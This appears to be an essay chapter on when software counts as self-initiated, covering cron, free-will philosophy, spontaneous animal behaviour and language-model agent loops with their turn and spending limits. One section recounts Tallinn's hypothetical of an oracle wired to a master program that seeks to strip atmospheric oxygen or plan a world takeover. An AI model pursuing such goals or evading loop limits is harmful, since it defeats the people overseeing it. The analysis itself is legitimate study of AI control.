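Every step has a cause outside itself. The two o'clock interrupt happened because cron, after its 1:59 check, scheduled a wake-up with the kernel for a minute later. The 1:59 check was triggered the same way, as were the ones before it, back to the first check after the computer was switched on. The operating system starts cron itself with a separate command, as *cron(8)* explains (Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues, 2013).

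The report therefore runs "by itself" only in the sense that nobody had to do anything more after the employee saved the line. Cron also handles cases the employee may not have thought about. When the clocks go forward and skip the hour containing two o'clock, it runs the missed job immediately, and when they go back, it avoids running the job twice.

A chat message reaches a server in much the same way as a timer signal does. The network hardware interrupts the processor when data arrives, and the kernel wakes the program that was waiting for it. Distinguishing the nightly report from a chatbot's reply therefore requires looking at what caused the interrupt, and the sceptic will ask how far back to look.

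### The same regress in people

Philosophers have long argued about a similar regress in human action. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can be truly responsible for anything they do, meaning responsible in such a way that it would at least make sense for eternal punishment or reward to be just.

Strawson argues that what people do for a reason depends on how they are mentally, so to be truly responsible for the action, they must be truly responsible for being that way. They must therefore have chosen to be that way. But a choice requires principles of choice, such as values and preferences, which he calls P1. To be responsible for P1, they must have chosen P1 using earlier principles, P2, and so on without end.

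Suppose a woman is generous at forty because at twenty she set out to become generous, and she did that because she already cared about other people. Either she had chosen to care, for some earlier reason, or she hadn't chosen it. Chance doesn't make her responsible for her generosity, because she isn't responsible for random events in her brain either. Strawson reports that in fifteen years only two of his students rejected the argument.

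Strawson's regress goes back through choices, whereas the sceptic's goes back through causes, most of which aren't choices. His conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. He accepts that people can change themselves and can be "proximally responsible" for some of the influences on their actions without being ultimately responsible. Someone who accepts every step of his argument can still distinguish an employee who writes a report unasked from one who writes it on the manager's orders.

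The sceptic can't easily keep that distinction. If having a prior cause prevents a run from being self-initiated, it should also prevent a human request from being a real beginning. The manager asks a chatbot for the sales figures because there is a meeting at ten, which was called because the accounts are late. By this standard, the manager is no more the origin of the chatbot's run than the clock is the origin of a cron job's run.

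Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, objects that Strawson's requirement of self-creation is too demanding, because it is either an implausible condition on the responsibility people believe they have or a plausible condition on a kind of responsibility nobody ever believed they had. It is debatable whether this defeats Strawson, who holds that belief in absolute responsibility is central to Western morality and religion. The same reply seems to me decisive against the sceptic about computers, because there is no comparable tradition for computers, and nobody who schedules a cron job expects it to be free of causes.

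Other philosophers stop the regress at the person. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, considers a man who shoots someone. The man isn't responsible for the shot if earlier events for which he wasn't responsible made him fire, or if nothing caused the shot. Chisholm concludes that the man himself, and not any event, must have caused at least one of the events involved, presumably one in his brain.

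Chisholm illustrates this with an example from Aristotle in which a man moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. The staff's motion causes the stone's motion, and Chisholm calls this ordinary causation between events "transeunt". When the man himself causes the event in his brain, Chisholm calls the causation "immanent". On his view, each person who acts responsibly is a "prime mover unmoved", a description some people would apply only to God.

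One objection is that there may be no difference between the man causing the brain event and the event simply happening. Chisholm answers that the difference is just that the man caused it in one case and not in the other, and that he did nothing further to cause it. He admits that this may not satisfy everyone, but points out that causation between events has the same problem, since nobody can say much about how "B caused A" differs from "B happened and then A happened" either.

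The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes another difficulty. A man called Leo decides to tell the truth, but until that moment he could have decided to lie. Since everything before the decision is the same in both cases, which decision he causes seems to be a matter of luck. Defenders can reply that the difference is in how Leo uses his free will, but critics will ask why causing a decision counts as using it.

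Even if Chisholm is right, his theory doesn't distinguish query-driven software from self-initiated software. He treats causation between inanimate things as a relation between events, which he calls transeunt causation, so everything in the two o'clock trace is transeunt. On his account, the chain of causes began with the employee who saved the line, not with the timer. A chatbot's reply also begins with a person, the one who typed the message.

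Some more recent theorists hold that all things, living or not, are causes in this basic sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an electron might then determine what it does without anything determining it to do so, and that what distinguishes a free agent may be acting for a purpose rather than originating its actions. Purpose concerns the choice of what to do, which is a different question from what starts a run.

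Compatibilists, who believe that people can be responsible even if earlier events fully determine their actions, offer a more useful model. In their view, responsibility depends on the kind of cause, so a threat or a hypnotist's command removes it but an ordinary desire doesn't. The distinction between query-driven and self-initiated systems can also depend on the kind of cause. Every run has causes, but those of a self-initiated run don't include a new human request.

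The sceptic still has a better objection, that the employee's line is also a human request, only an old one. This raises the question of when a request stops being fresh.

### The nearest cause

One way to answer is to look only at what triggered the run. A run triggered by a clock then counts as self-initiated, no matter who set the clock, while a run triggered by a person's message counts as a response to a new request.

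According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele makes a similar distinction between proximal and ultimate control. Proximal control depends on the fairly direct causes of what someone does. Someone has ultimate control over a decision only if outside events were never enough on their own to cause it.

The immediate cause of a run is easy to find because servers usually log it, but it can change while everything else about the run stays the same. For example, Anthropic offers scheduled tasks that combine a saved prompt with a trigger such as a nightly schedule, and each task also has a "Run now" button. Pressing the button starts a run with the same prompt and tools as the scheduled run. The immediate cause also differs between a run and the model calls within it, because a program makes almost every call, even in an ordinary chat.

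### What the request fixed

Another approach is to ask how far the request determined the run's timing and content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example as evidence that actions have causes. Tony goes to the shop for a chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she hadn't asked, he wouldn't have gone, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that.

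The same method works on software. We can change the request to see what changes in the run, then keep the request the same to see what can still vary. Tony's wife specified the kind of cake, but perhaps not the shop or the hour. Timing and content are best judged separately, since a user who types "surprise me" to a chatbot sets the exact timing but leaves the content almost entirely open.

This measures only how much the requester determines. The rest may depend on something other than the program, as a thermostat's timing depends on the weather. So even when a request leaves a lot open, that isn't evidence that the program took any initiative.

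### If every human message stopped

The silence test is a new proposal, not one from the literature. It concerns a system's future rather than its past. The test is to work out what would keep running, and for how long, if from this moment nobody sent the system anything, including requests, corrections, approvals and clicks. The power would stay on and other programs would carry on as before.

Any query-driven system would only finish its current run. An idle chatbot would do nothing more, and one in the middle of a reply would finish it, which might take a few seconds. The shop's report would still go out tomorrow night and the night after that.

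The regress doesn't arise here, because the test doesn't trace anything to its origin. Everyone, including the sceptic, can agree that the employee's line helps to cause tomorrow's report. The test is only whether the report needs anything further from a person.

A test that imagines people no longer sending messages has to specify which messages stop. If people stop writing only to the system itself, a spam filter stays busy because they still email one another. If they stop writing altogether, it has only automated mail to sort. The first version fits the question better, since nobody who emails a friend is asking the friend's spam filter to do anything. In both versions, requests from other programs continue, including any in chains of requests that no human started.

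### Four systems

An alarm clock set for seven every morning triggers each ring itself, but its owner chose both the time and the sound. If nobody touched it again, it would ring every morning until the battery ran out, perhaps for years.

The nightly report is similar, but less of it is fixed in advance. If the shop used one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks instead of cron, the report would run on Anthropic's servers even with the employee's laptop closed. The schedule sets the time to within a few minutes and the saved prompt sets the job, but the day's figures and the wording of the summary are new each time. The task would keep running until a person switched it off.

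Anthropic also distinguishes saved requests from live ones in a way that changes what a program may do. Its documentation specifies that a saved prompt is not live user input when a scheduled run starts, so it can't count as approval for an action during the run. The employee who wrote the prompt may be entitled to approve the action, but has to do so at the time.

The coding agent is a harder case. Suppose a developer asked it two hours ago to find out why a website is slow, and it is now rewriting a test file. The developer started the run, but the latest call came from the harness. The request determined when the run started and what its goal was, but very little about what the agent is doing now. If the developer sent nothing more, the agent would continue until it finished, reached a limit or needed permission. That could take only seconds if the harness requires approval for every command,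 but without that requirement the same model with the same request might run for hours.

Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is an example of a self-rescheduling assistant. It has a command that repeats a prompt, and if the user doesn't give an interval, the model picks a delay of one minute to one hour after each round. It picks a short delay when a piece of work is about to finish and a longer one when nothing is pending, and it can end the loop when the task is complete. Each new round starts because of the model's own earlier output. If the delays are whole minutes, the next three rounds have 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 possible timings, and the user's request doesn't determine which one occurs.

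The user can leave out the prompt as well. The tool then supplies a standard one, which has the model continue unfinished work, look after the current proposed code change and, if there is nothing else to do, look for bugs. The standard prompt does not allow new initiatives beyond these tasks. Without further input from the user, the loop could continue for up to seven days, or about 10,000 rounds at the shortest delay, unless the session closes sooner. After seven days, it runs one last time and deletes itself.

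| System | Nearest cause | What the request fixed | If every human message stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | A clock | Time and content | Rings daily until the battery dies |
| Nightly report | A clock | Time and task, but not the figures or wording | Runs nightly until something breaks |
| Coding agent after two hours | A person for the run, the harness for the latest call | The start and the goal | Continues until it finishes, reaches a limit or needs permission |
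| Self-rescheduling assistant | Its own earlier output | At most the task | Continues for up to seven days |

The alarm clock shows the conflict most clearly. Judged by its nearest cause, it is self-initiated, and it would run longer than anything else in the table, but its owner decided in advance everything it does. The coding agent is nearly the opposite. A person started it and it will probably stop today, but the request specified little of what it is doing.

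The silence test measures how long a system goes on without people. I think it is right to rank an alarm clock above an assistant that chooses its own working hours, though this may seem absurd. The assistant ranks lower because Anthropic gave its loop an expiry date, which the alarm clock doesn't have. Removing that date would let the assistant run longer without changing what it decides in any round.

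None of these tests gives a natural point at which a system becomes self-initiated. A request can change gradually from "do it now" to "do it in ten minutes", "do it tonight" and "do it every night", and no step is obviously the one where the request becomes too old to count as the trigger. The share of a run that a request determines also varies continuously, as does the time a system would keep running without further input. A nervous system would keep running for a long time, because it is active even without an outside stimulus.

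Systems can still be compared when the measures agree. The self-rescheduling assistant, for example, is more self-initiated than a chatbot on all three. When the measures disagree, as they do for the alarm clock, giving a separate answer for each is clearer than arguing over whether the clock starts itself.

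## What does spontaneous behaviour in animals show about machine initiative?

Animals act without being asked, so they are a natural comparison for machines that start things themselves. Over the past century, physiologists have found that nervous systems can produce activity without an outside stimulus. A language model, by contrast, is inactive between calls, and the randomness in its replies doesn't change that. But spontaneous activity in animals can also be very simple, and some of it doesn't require a goal or a brain.

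### Reflexes and the musical box

In the early twentieth century, the British physiologist Charles Sherrington, then the leading authority on movement, explained longer actions such as walking as chains of reflexes, which are movements caused by a stimulus through the nervous system. Each movement produces new sensations, which cause the next movement. But the biologist T. H. Huxley had earlier suggested that a nerve impulse might be more like pressing the stop of a musical box, which then plays a whole tune, than like striking one piano key, as Calabrese and Marder (2026) recount in *Blue plaque review series*.

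Thomas Graham Brown tested the idea of a chain in 1911, in Sherrington's laboratory. He cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from cats' hind legs to the spinal cord. He disabled every muscle in those legs except two that move one ankle, and attached these to levers that recorded their contractions. He then cut the spinal cord just above the part that controls the hind legs. The ankle bent and stayed bent for a while, then the two muscles began to contract in turn, almost exactly as they do in normal stepping.

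The rhythm must have come from the spinal cord. Graham Brown proposed that the cord contains one centre for bending the leg and another for straightening it, and that each inhibits the other. The active centre suppresses the other until the active one fatigues or the suppressed one rebounds, and then they switch roles. Sensation only adjusts the steps to the ground.

Other physiologists largely ignored Graham Brown for half a century. Opinion shifted after 1961, when Donald Wilson showed that locusts could beat their wings in rhythm without any sensation from the wings. Yet Wilson's locusts needed wind on their heads, and Graham Brown's cats began stepping because he cut their spinal cords. In both cases the nervous system produced the pattern, but something outside it was the trigger. Ikeda and Wiersma later found that a crayfish's nerve cord, removed from the animal and kept in good condition,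 produces the rhythm of the swimming limbs spontaneously, with no outside trigger.

Sherrington was wrong to describe walking as a chain of reflexes, but a chain is a fair description of a coding agent like Bolin's, in which the result of each action prompts the next. An agent that received no results would soon have no basis for choosing its next action.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner drew a related distinction between behaviour that a stimulus elicits and behaviour that an animal emits. A puff of air elicits a blink. A rat in a new cage emits its first press of a lever, meaning that no observer can find a stimulus that reliably produces it. If the rat then gets food, it presses more often. Skinner thought that emitted behaviour still had causes, and he looked for its explanation in the consequences of the animal's earlier behaviour.

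### Flies in a white drum

Emitted behaviour might still be a response to something nobody noticed, or just noise in an imperfect nervous system. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tried to rule out both with fruit flies. They glued each fly to a small hook and hung it inside an evenly lit white drum. The fly beat its wings in place while a meter recorded its attempts to turn. Thirteen flies each flew like this for 30 minutes. Two other groups of thirteen could steer the drum, which was marked with a stripe for one group and an even pattern for the other.

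The flies in the blank drum kept making sudden turns although nothing around them changed. If noise alone caused the turns, the gaps between them should look like the output of some random process, so the researchers compared them with several. The simplest produces turns at a constant average rate, much as radioactive atoms decay, but the flies had too many long gaps to fit it. A process whose rate varies at random produced enough long gaps, but their order didn't matter, whereas the flies' gaps had a pattern that disappeared when they were shuffled. A more elaborate cascade of random processes had some of this long-range order, though less than the flies.

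Finally, Maye and colleagues used part of each recording to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, in which a small difference can have a large effect later, predicted it better than linear ones. They concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic but unstable process that produces turns nobody can predict exactly.

Their evidence against the idea that the turning is pure noise is stronger than their evidence for the initiator. They hadn't located the initiator in the brain, and when they tuned a simulated fly to show the same nonlinear signature, its turning no longer resembled a real fly's. The experiment also studied only turns made by flies already in flight, so it doesn't address what makes a fly take off.

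Efficient exploration may not need a brain. In *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion*, researchers blocked signalling in the brains and sensory neurons of fly larvae and tracked their crawling. The larvae still mixed many short moves with a few very long ones. The frequency of moves of length ℓ was roughly proportional to ℓ^−1.96, so doubling the length made a move about a quarter as common. In theory, an exponent of −2 is best for finding scattered food without clues to its location.

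### A leech that can go either way

A leech touched near its tail will usually swim or crawl away. *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches* describes an experiment in which Briggman and colleagues (2005) studied this choice in a nerve cord removed from the animal. When they stimulated a nerve electrically, the cord produced the pattern for swimming about half the time and for crawling the other half.

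Researchers used voltage-sensitive dyes to record nearly all the neurons on one surface of a ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells. The combined activity of a small group of cells showed whether the animal would swim or crawl an average of 290 milliseconds before the activity of any later cell did on its own. Changing the voltage of one cell in this early group, cell 208, biased whether the animal swam or crawled.

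*Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) counts a leech's different responses to identical stimulation as decision-making. But the experimenters started every trial, so the leech's nervous system determined only how to respond. Similarly, a chatbot may give two different answers to the same question, but a user has to ask it first.

### Press the button whenever you like

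Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, studied the opposite case, in which the action is fixed and the timing is open. Sixteen people watched a dot circle a clock face every three seconds. After one full circle, they could press a button whenever they liked, but they were told not to plan the moment.

Before such movements, electrical activity over the brain's motor areas builds up for a second or more. Researchers call this the readiness potential, and many took it as a sign that the brain prepares a movement well before the person is aware of deciding to move. Schurger and colleagues suggested that it could be mostly noise. In their model, a level of activity x changes in each small time step Δt by

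Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a constant push from the instruction to move, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a fresh random number, and c sets the size of the noise. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. With c set at 0.1, the best fit had I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298.

Without noise, x would rise until the push and the leak balanced, at I/k = 0.22, and the person would never press the button. The noise makes x wander around that level with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it usually reaches the threshold of 0.298 within seconds. Lining up many recordings of x at the moment of crossing and averaging them gives a smooth rise, because each recording ends when x happened to be high. This average closely matched the early part of the measured readiness potential.

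The researchers also played clicks at unpredictable moments and asked people to press the button as soon as they heard one. Before the fastest responses, brain activity had already shifted towards the readiness potential, although people couldn't have known a click was coming. The model predicts this, because x would sometimes be close to the threshold by chance when a click came.

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object that nobody has measured these fluctuations directly. They show that a rival model can also account for the waiting times, the readiness potential and the effect of the clicks. This model draws a random speed and starting point when each trial begins and adds no noise after that. Even in the original model, the noise contributes less to reaching the threshold than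 people tend to assume. By the time x crosses the threshold, the push has added an average of 0.7 units, much of which leaks away, while the noise's ups and downs cancel out on average. Bogler and colleagues compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door, who supplies most of the force, and the noise to a weak person rattling it, who determines when it opens.

*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason to doubt that noise is the whole explanation. Participants could skip a tedious wait whenever they chose in some trials, and had to skip it on instruction in others. Their brain activity became more similar from trial to trial before the skips they chose, which suggests a consistent process of preparation.

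The push matters more than the noise for the question of initiative, because it represents the experimenter's request. *The performance of mind* points out that people in these experiments have already decided to move and that only the exact moment is open. Neuroscientists call the movements self-initiated, although a programmer might describe the setup as a standing instruction with flexible timing.

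### What spontaneity is good for

A fly that turns for no apparent reason wastes energy. Brembs, who also worked on the fly experiment, argues that complete predictability is worse because other animals exploit it. For example, many fish escape by bending sharply away from a sudden change in pressure. The tentacled snake triggers this response with a part of its body behind its head, so that the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches are harder to trick because they run from a slight movement of air at an angle that no predator can predict.

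Spontaneity also helps an animal learn what it controls. In one experiment, a beam heats a tethered fly whenever the fly turns left and turns off when it turns right. The fly has no cue from its surroundings that turning affects the heat, so it has to try some turns to find out. Similarly, Skinner's rats had to press the lever on their own before food could reward them for pressing it.

Martin Heisenberg, another fly researcher, went further. According to Brembs, Heisenberg holds that active processes in flies, such as shifting attention from one part of a scene to another, involve the basic freedom that a modern concept of free will requires.

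One objection is that behaviour can be unpredictable without showing initiative. Brembs accepts that randomness alone isn't enough, and observes that nobody would hold a person responsible for harm done during an epileptic seizure. He favours a two-stage account, in which one process generates options partly by chance and a second selects among them according to the individual's reasons and desires. The flies in the white drum are evidence for the first stage at most. Maye and colleagues suggest that the flies were probably looking for a way out. If so, the turning as a whole had a purpose even if no single turn did, but the statistics can't show whether this was the case.

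The meaning of "free will" is also disputed. *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, a philosophy paper, notes that philosophers usually tie the term to human traits such as deserving praise or blame, and that Brembs means something closer to "free agency". Agent theorists don't require moral responsibility, but they do require goal-directed behaviour, and a random turn need not be goal-directed.

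### Random words and an idle brain

A language model's replies vary because of sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, a hundred identical calls will give about 70 "yes" answers. Sampling happens only when the model is called, so adding randomness can't produce an answer without a call.

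This makes the model comparable to the cockroach or the leech's nerve cord, where an outside event starts a response whose content varies, and much less like the flies. Sampling can serve one of the purposes that Brembs gives for spontaneity, because developers often train a model by having it produce several answers to a question and rewarding the better ones, though someone still has to ask the question.

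Builders could easily add random timing as well. A short program could roll a virtual die every minute and call the model whenever it rolled a six. The calls would come at unpredictable times, six minutes apart on average. The product would then be self-initiated, but few people would say that the random timing had given it initiative.

An assistant that schedules its own next round, such as Claude Code's loop, is a partial exception. The model chooses the delay, so random sampling can affect when the next round starts. But this sampling happens during a call, and an ordinary timer then counts down the delay.

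A brain has no equivalent of the time between calls to a model. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that nearly all the interneurons in the worm *C. elegans*, which connect other neurons, show spontaneous activity related to movement commands. The review therefore recommends understanding this activity before studying how the worm responds to a stimulus. But not all brain activity is a sign of deciding. *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* attributes much of the activity across a walking fly's brain to walking itself and to sensations from the body.

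In the model of the button press, random inputs can eventually trigger a movement because x carries over from one moment to the next. Noise has a very different effect in a language model because no such quantity changes between calls. Even a stored conversation stays the same until the next message arrives.

### Machines that come closer

The engineered systems closest to animals in this respect are those whose internal state keeps changing while they wait. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that explore according to a deterministic internal law, without using random numbers. Their behaviour still varies, and an observer can't identify the source of the variation, just as someone watching an animal can't. These robots still receive constant sensory input, as living brains do.

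An even closer case is a circuit, described by Calabrese and Marder, that joined a living leech neuron to an electronic one made of silicon. At first both neurons fired steadily. When the experimenters let each neuron inhibit the other, the two began to fire in alternating bursts, as Graham Brown's two centres would. The circuit then needed no further outside signal to keep its rhythm.

That circuit has no goal, and the larvae with silenced brains probably had none either. In animals, spontaneous activity comes with hunger, fear and other drives because evolution shaped them together. Engineers can build goals and spontaneous activity separately. A poker program may play to win and vary its bets so that opponents can't exploit it, yet do nothing until its turn comes.

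Brembs's argument also depends on animals having predators and competitors. It explains why animals behave unpredictably, but gives no reason to expect a language model to start acting between calls unless somebody builds a system that lets it.

Spontaneity is also of little use in judging danger, which depends on what a system can affect. Every fly in the analysis made at least 300 turns in half an hour, or at least one every six seconds on average. In the blank drum, those turns changed nothing the fly could see.

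## How does feeding a model's output back to it produce a running process?

A program can call a model, add the output to the model's next input, and call the model again. Each call still ends with an answer, but together the calls form a process that can continue long after anyone last sent a request. Jaan Tallinn described this possibility in 2011 as an objection to Holden Karnofsky's idea of an AI that works like Google Maps. Language models did not become capable enough to be useful in such a loop until years later.

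### Tallinn's master program

In emails with Tallinn that May, Karnofsky described an AI whose core was two lines of code. The first predicted the outcome of a hypothetical action and the second printed the prediction. Tallinn replied that such an oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions, was inherently unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. He imagined a master program that repeatedly queried the oracle about which packets of data to send to the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. The master program would need no intelligence of its own, but the pair would be a powerful optimiser. Tallinn thought someone might even connect them by accident.

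Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless the user hooks the car up to it, a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Ten days later, Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to make the system act in the world by adding a "main loop". Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure how much the resulting system could achieve, because a master program that could only send data might accomplish less than a healthy person with plenty of money.

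Karnofsky also described a loop that a greedy owner might use to have an AI improve itself. The AI would modify its prediction function, search for a plan to take over the world, and repeat until the plan was fast and certain enough, then stop and display it. By Karnofsky's test this program is a tool, because it ends by displaying its result. But it could call the prediction function thousands of times without anyone making a request in between.

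### The loop in seven lines

With a language model in place of the oracle, the master program looks roughly like this:

```
history = instructions + request
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    history = history + output
    if output contains no requested action: stop
    reply = carry_out(output)
    history = history + reply
```

Only the third line involves a model. The rest is the harness. *The agent loop*, GitHub's documentation for its Copilot coding agent, describes that agent's harness as "purely mechanical".

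The same loop fits in one line of mathematics. Let hₜ be the history before call number t, f the model, and eₜ the environment's reply, such as the contents of a file or an error message. If + means joining texts end to end, then

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ) + eₜ

In words, the next history is the current history, plus the model's output on it, plus the environment's reply. An ordinary chat follows the same recurrence, with the user's next message as eₜ. A builder can therefore turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model, by having a program supply eₜ instead of a person.

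The model keeps nothing between calls, so what carries the run forward is the history that the harness stores and whatever the run has changed in the world. Sending the whole history every time repeats a lot of text. If every round adds 1,000 words, after 100 rounds the history is 100,000 words long, but the harness has sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 words. Services avoid most of the repeated work by caching the part they have already processed. Bolin explains that this works in Codex because the old text is an exact prefix of the new text.

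When the harness summarizes a history that has grown too long, the model continues from the summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation for agent developers that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and recommends putting permanent rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be working from a paraphrase of the person's original request.

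### A smaller loop inside each call

Text generation is itself a loop. Each time the program that runs a model has sampled the next token, which is a word or part of a word, it adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If xₖ is the text after k tokens and sₖ is the next token picked, then

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + sₖ

This loop is the recurrence described earlier, but without an environment. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model, and every pass after the first depends on the model's earlier output. The loop ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker or the answer reaches its maximum length.

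A chatbot feeds each word of its answer back into the model to produce the next, but nobody would call it self-initiated for that reason, so feeding output back can't be enough on its own. A loop around the model differs from this loop inside the call because the outside world can change the text between rounds, and because the outer loop has a maximum length only if a builder sets one.

### Five steps of a repair job

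Anthropic's documentation includes a short example in which a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. The table splits that run into five steps.

| Step | Person | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses the task, the permissions and any limits | Adds instructions and a list of tools, then makes the first call | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Nothing | Runs the tests and returns three failures | Requests a test run |
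| 3 | Nothing | Returns the contents of two files | Requests the code and its tests |
| 4 | Approves the edit, if the settings require it | Makes the edit, reruns the tests and returns three passes | Requests an edit and another test run |
| 5 | Reads the result | Finds no requested action and ends the loop | Writes a closing message |

The developer made one request, and the harness called the model four times. The developer set the goal, but the model's output determined which files to open, what to change and whether to test the change.

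The decision to stop is harder to attribute. GitHub says the model decides, which is fair, since the model could have requested another action in step 5. But the run ended only because the harness treats a message without a requested action as the end. Builders can change that rule, and several products now use a different one.

Copilot has an "autopilot" mode in which the model must explicitly mark the task as complete. If the model stops without doing so, the harness inserts a message, labelled as the user's, that tells it to keep working and discourages it from declaring the task finished because of an open question or an error. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a command called /goal that lets the user set a condition, such as a minimum speed score for a web page. Whenever the first model tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and, if it isn't met, sends the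 first back to work. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the page for an add-on with nearly 200,000 installations, describes a simpler method. When the agent tries to exit, the add-on stops it and supplies the original prompt again, leaving the changed files in place for the next round.

The same closing message could therefore end the run in one harness and start another round in a different one. In the second case, the model would be just as dependent on calls as before.

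### Limits on turns and money

Running Anthropic's loop without a limit is fine for fixing three failing tests, but a task such as "improve this codebase" has no clear end. Developers can set a maximum number of turns, each made up of one model call and the actions that follow from it. With a maximum of two, the repair job would have ended before the edit, with an error instead of a closing message.

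A turn limit guarantees a bound on how much the model generates. With at most 50 turns and 4,000 tokens per output, a run can't produce more than 200,000 tokens, whatever the outputs contain. For the run to end, the requested actions must also finish, so Codex's tool for running commands has a time limit setting. Like the one-minute deadline for the shared printer, the turn limit replaces a liveness property with a safety property.

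Spending caps are less exact than turn limits. Anthropic's harness can count the cost of a response only after it arrives, so a run can exceed its cap. If a run with a $5 cap has spent $4.90 and the next response costs 40 cents, the total will be $5.30, plus anything that helper agents spend before they stop. The spending cap covers the whole conversation, but the turn limit applies only to the work on one message. If the user sends another message during the run and it is still waiting when the run reaches its turn limit, the harness starts a new turn count for that message but carries over the spending total.

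Some harnesses also let another program stop a run. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lists this option alongside limits on turns and tokens. Refusing permission for a single action doesn't by itself stop the run. In Anthropic's harness, the refusal goes into the history as that action's result, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

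Programmers first put loops like this around language models on a large scale in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a gaming and software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March. It had the model split a user's goal into smaller tasks, then worked through them with further calls to the model. BabyAGI, from about the same time, repeatedly had the model create tasks, carry them out and prioritize the rest. According to IBM's *What is BabyAGI?*, a user only had to write an objective and a first task, then start the program with one command.

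Fast Company Middle East reported that some people called such programs "recursive" because each question to the model was based on the result of the previous one. Fortune (2023) suggested that BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business.

The programs were much easier to start than to rely on. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, written by otherwise enthusiastic investors, reported that agents got stuck repeating one task, or made up a step that didn't exist and couldn't get past it because they received little outside feedback. The recurrence helps explain these failures. When eₜ contains little information, the next history consists mostly of the model's own text, and a misunderstanding in the first task list remains in the history that every later call builds on.

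### How small errors add up

Even without such misunderstandings, a long chain of steps is fragile. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of getting through t steps is then pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

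H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table uses s = 0.5, so its last column gives the length of task at which the model has an even chance.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A model that is right 95% of the time may be good enough as a chatbot, but it will almost certainly fail in a loop of 100 steps. Small improvements are valuable for the same reason. Going from 99% to 99.9% would hardly be noticeable in a chat, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible in a loop.

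The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied similar reasoning to text generation in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates text from its own earlier output, as in the smaller loop above. The mathematics is correct, but LeCun's conclusion assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that matched common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so errors accumulated faster than they would have at a constant error rate.

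To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to make a chosen fraction of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse a model did on turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still affected them. This is probably because a model trained to continue text in the most probable way tends to follow a series of wrong answers with another wrong answer. The simple formula for feeding output back does not account for this effect.

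Shortening the history doesn't reliably help. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect. But Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found on other tasks that success fell faster with length when models were given a shortened history. The outcome presumably depends on whether later steps need what the harness removed.

Mittal's experiments show how badly a constant error rate can fit, though they used models that were already old and so are weak evidence about current ones. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in every attempt with four links but in only 20% of attempts with eight. If the error rate were constant, a 20% success rate over eight links would mean about 45% over four, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research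 on long tasks, also reports evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage instead of spreading evenly.

There is some evidence in the opposite direction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's chance of failing might be constant for each minute the task would take a human. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he later concluded from a newer analysis that the rate probably falls.

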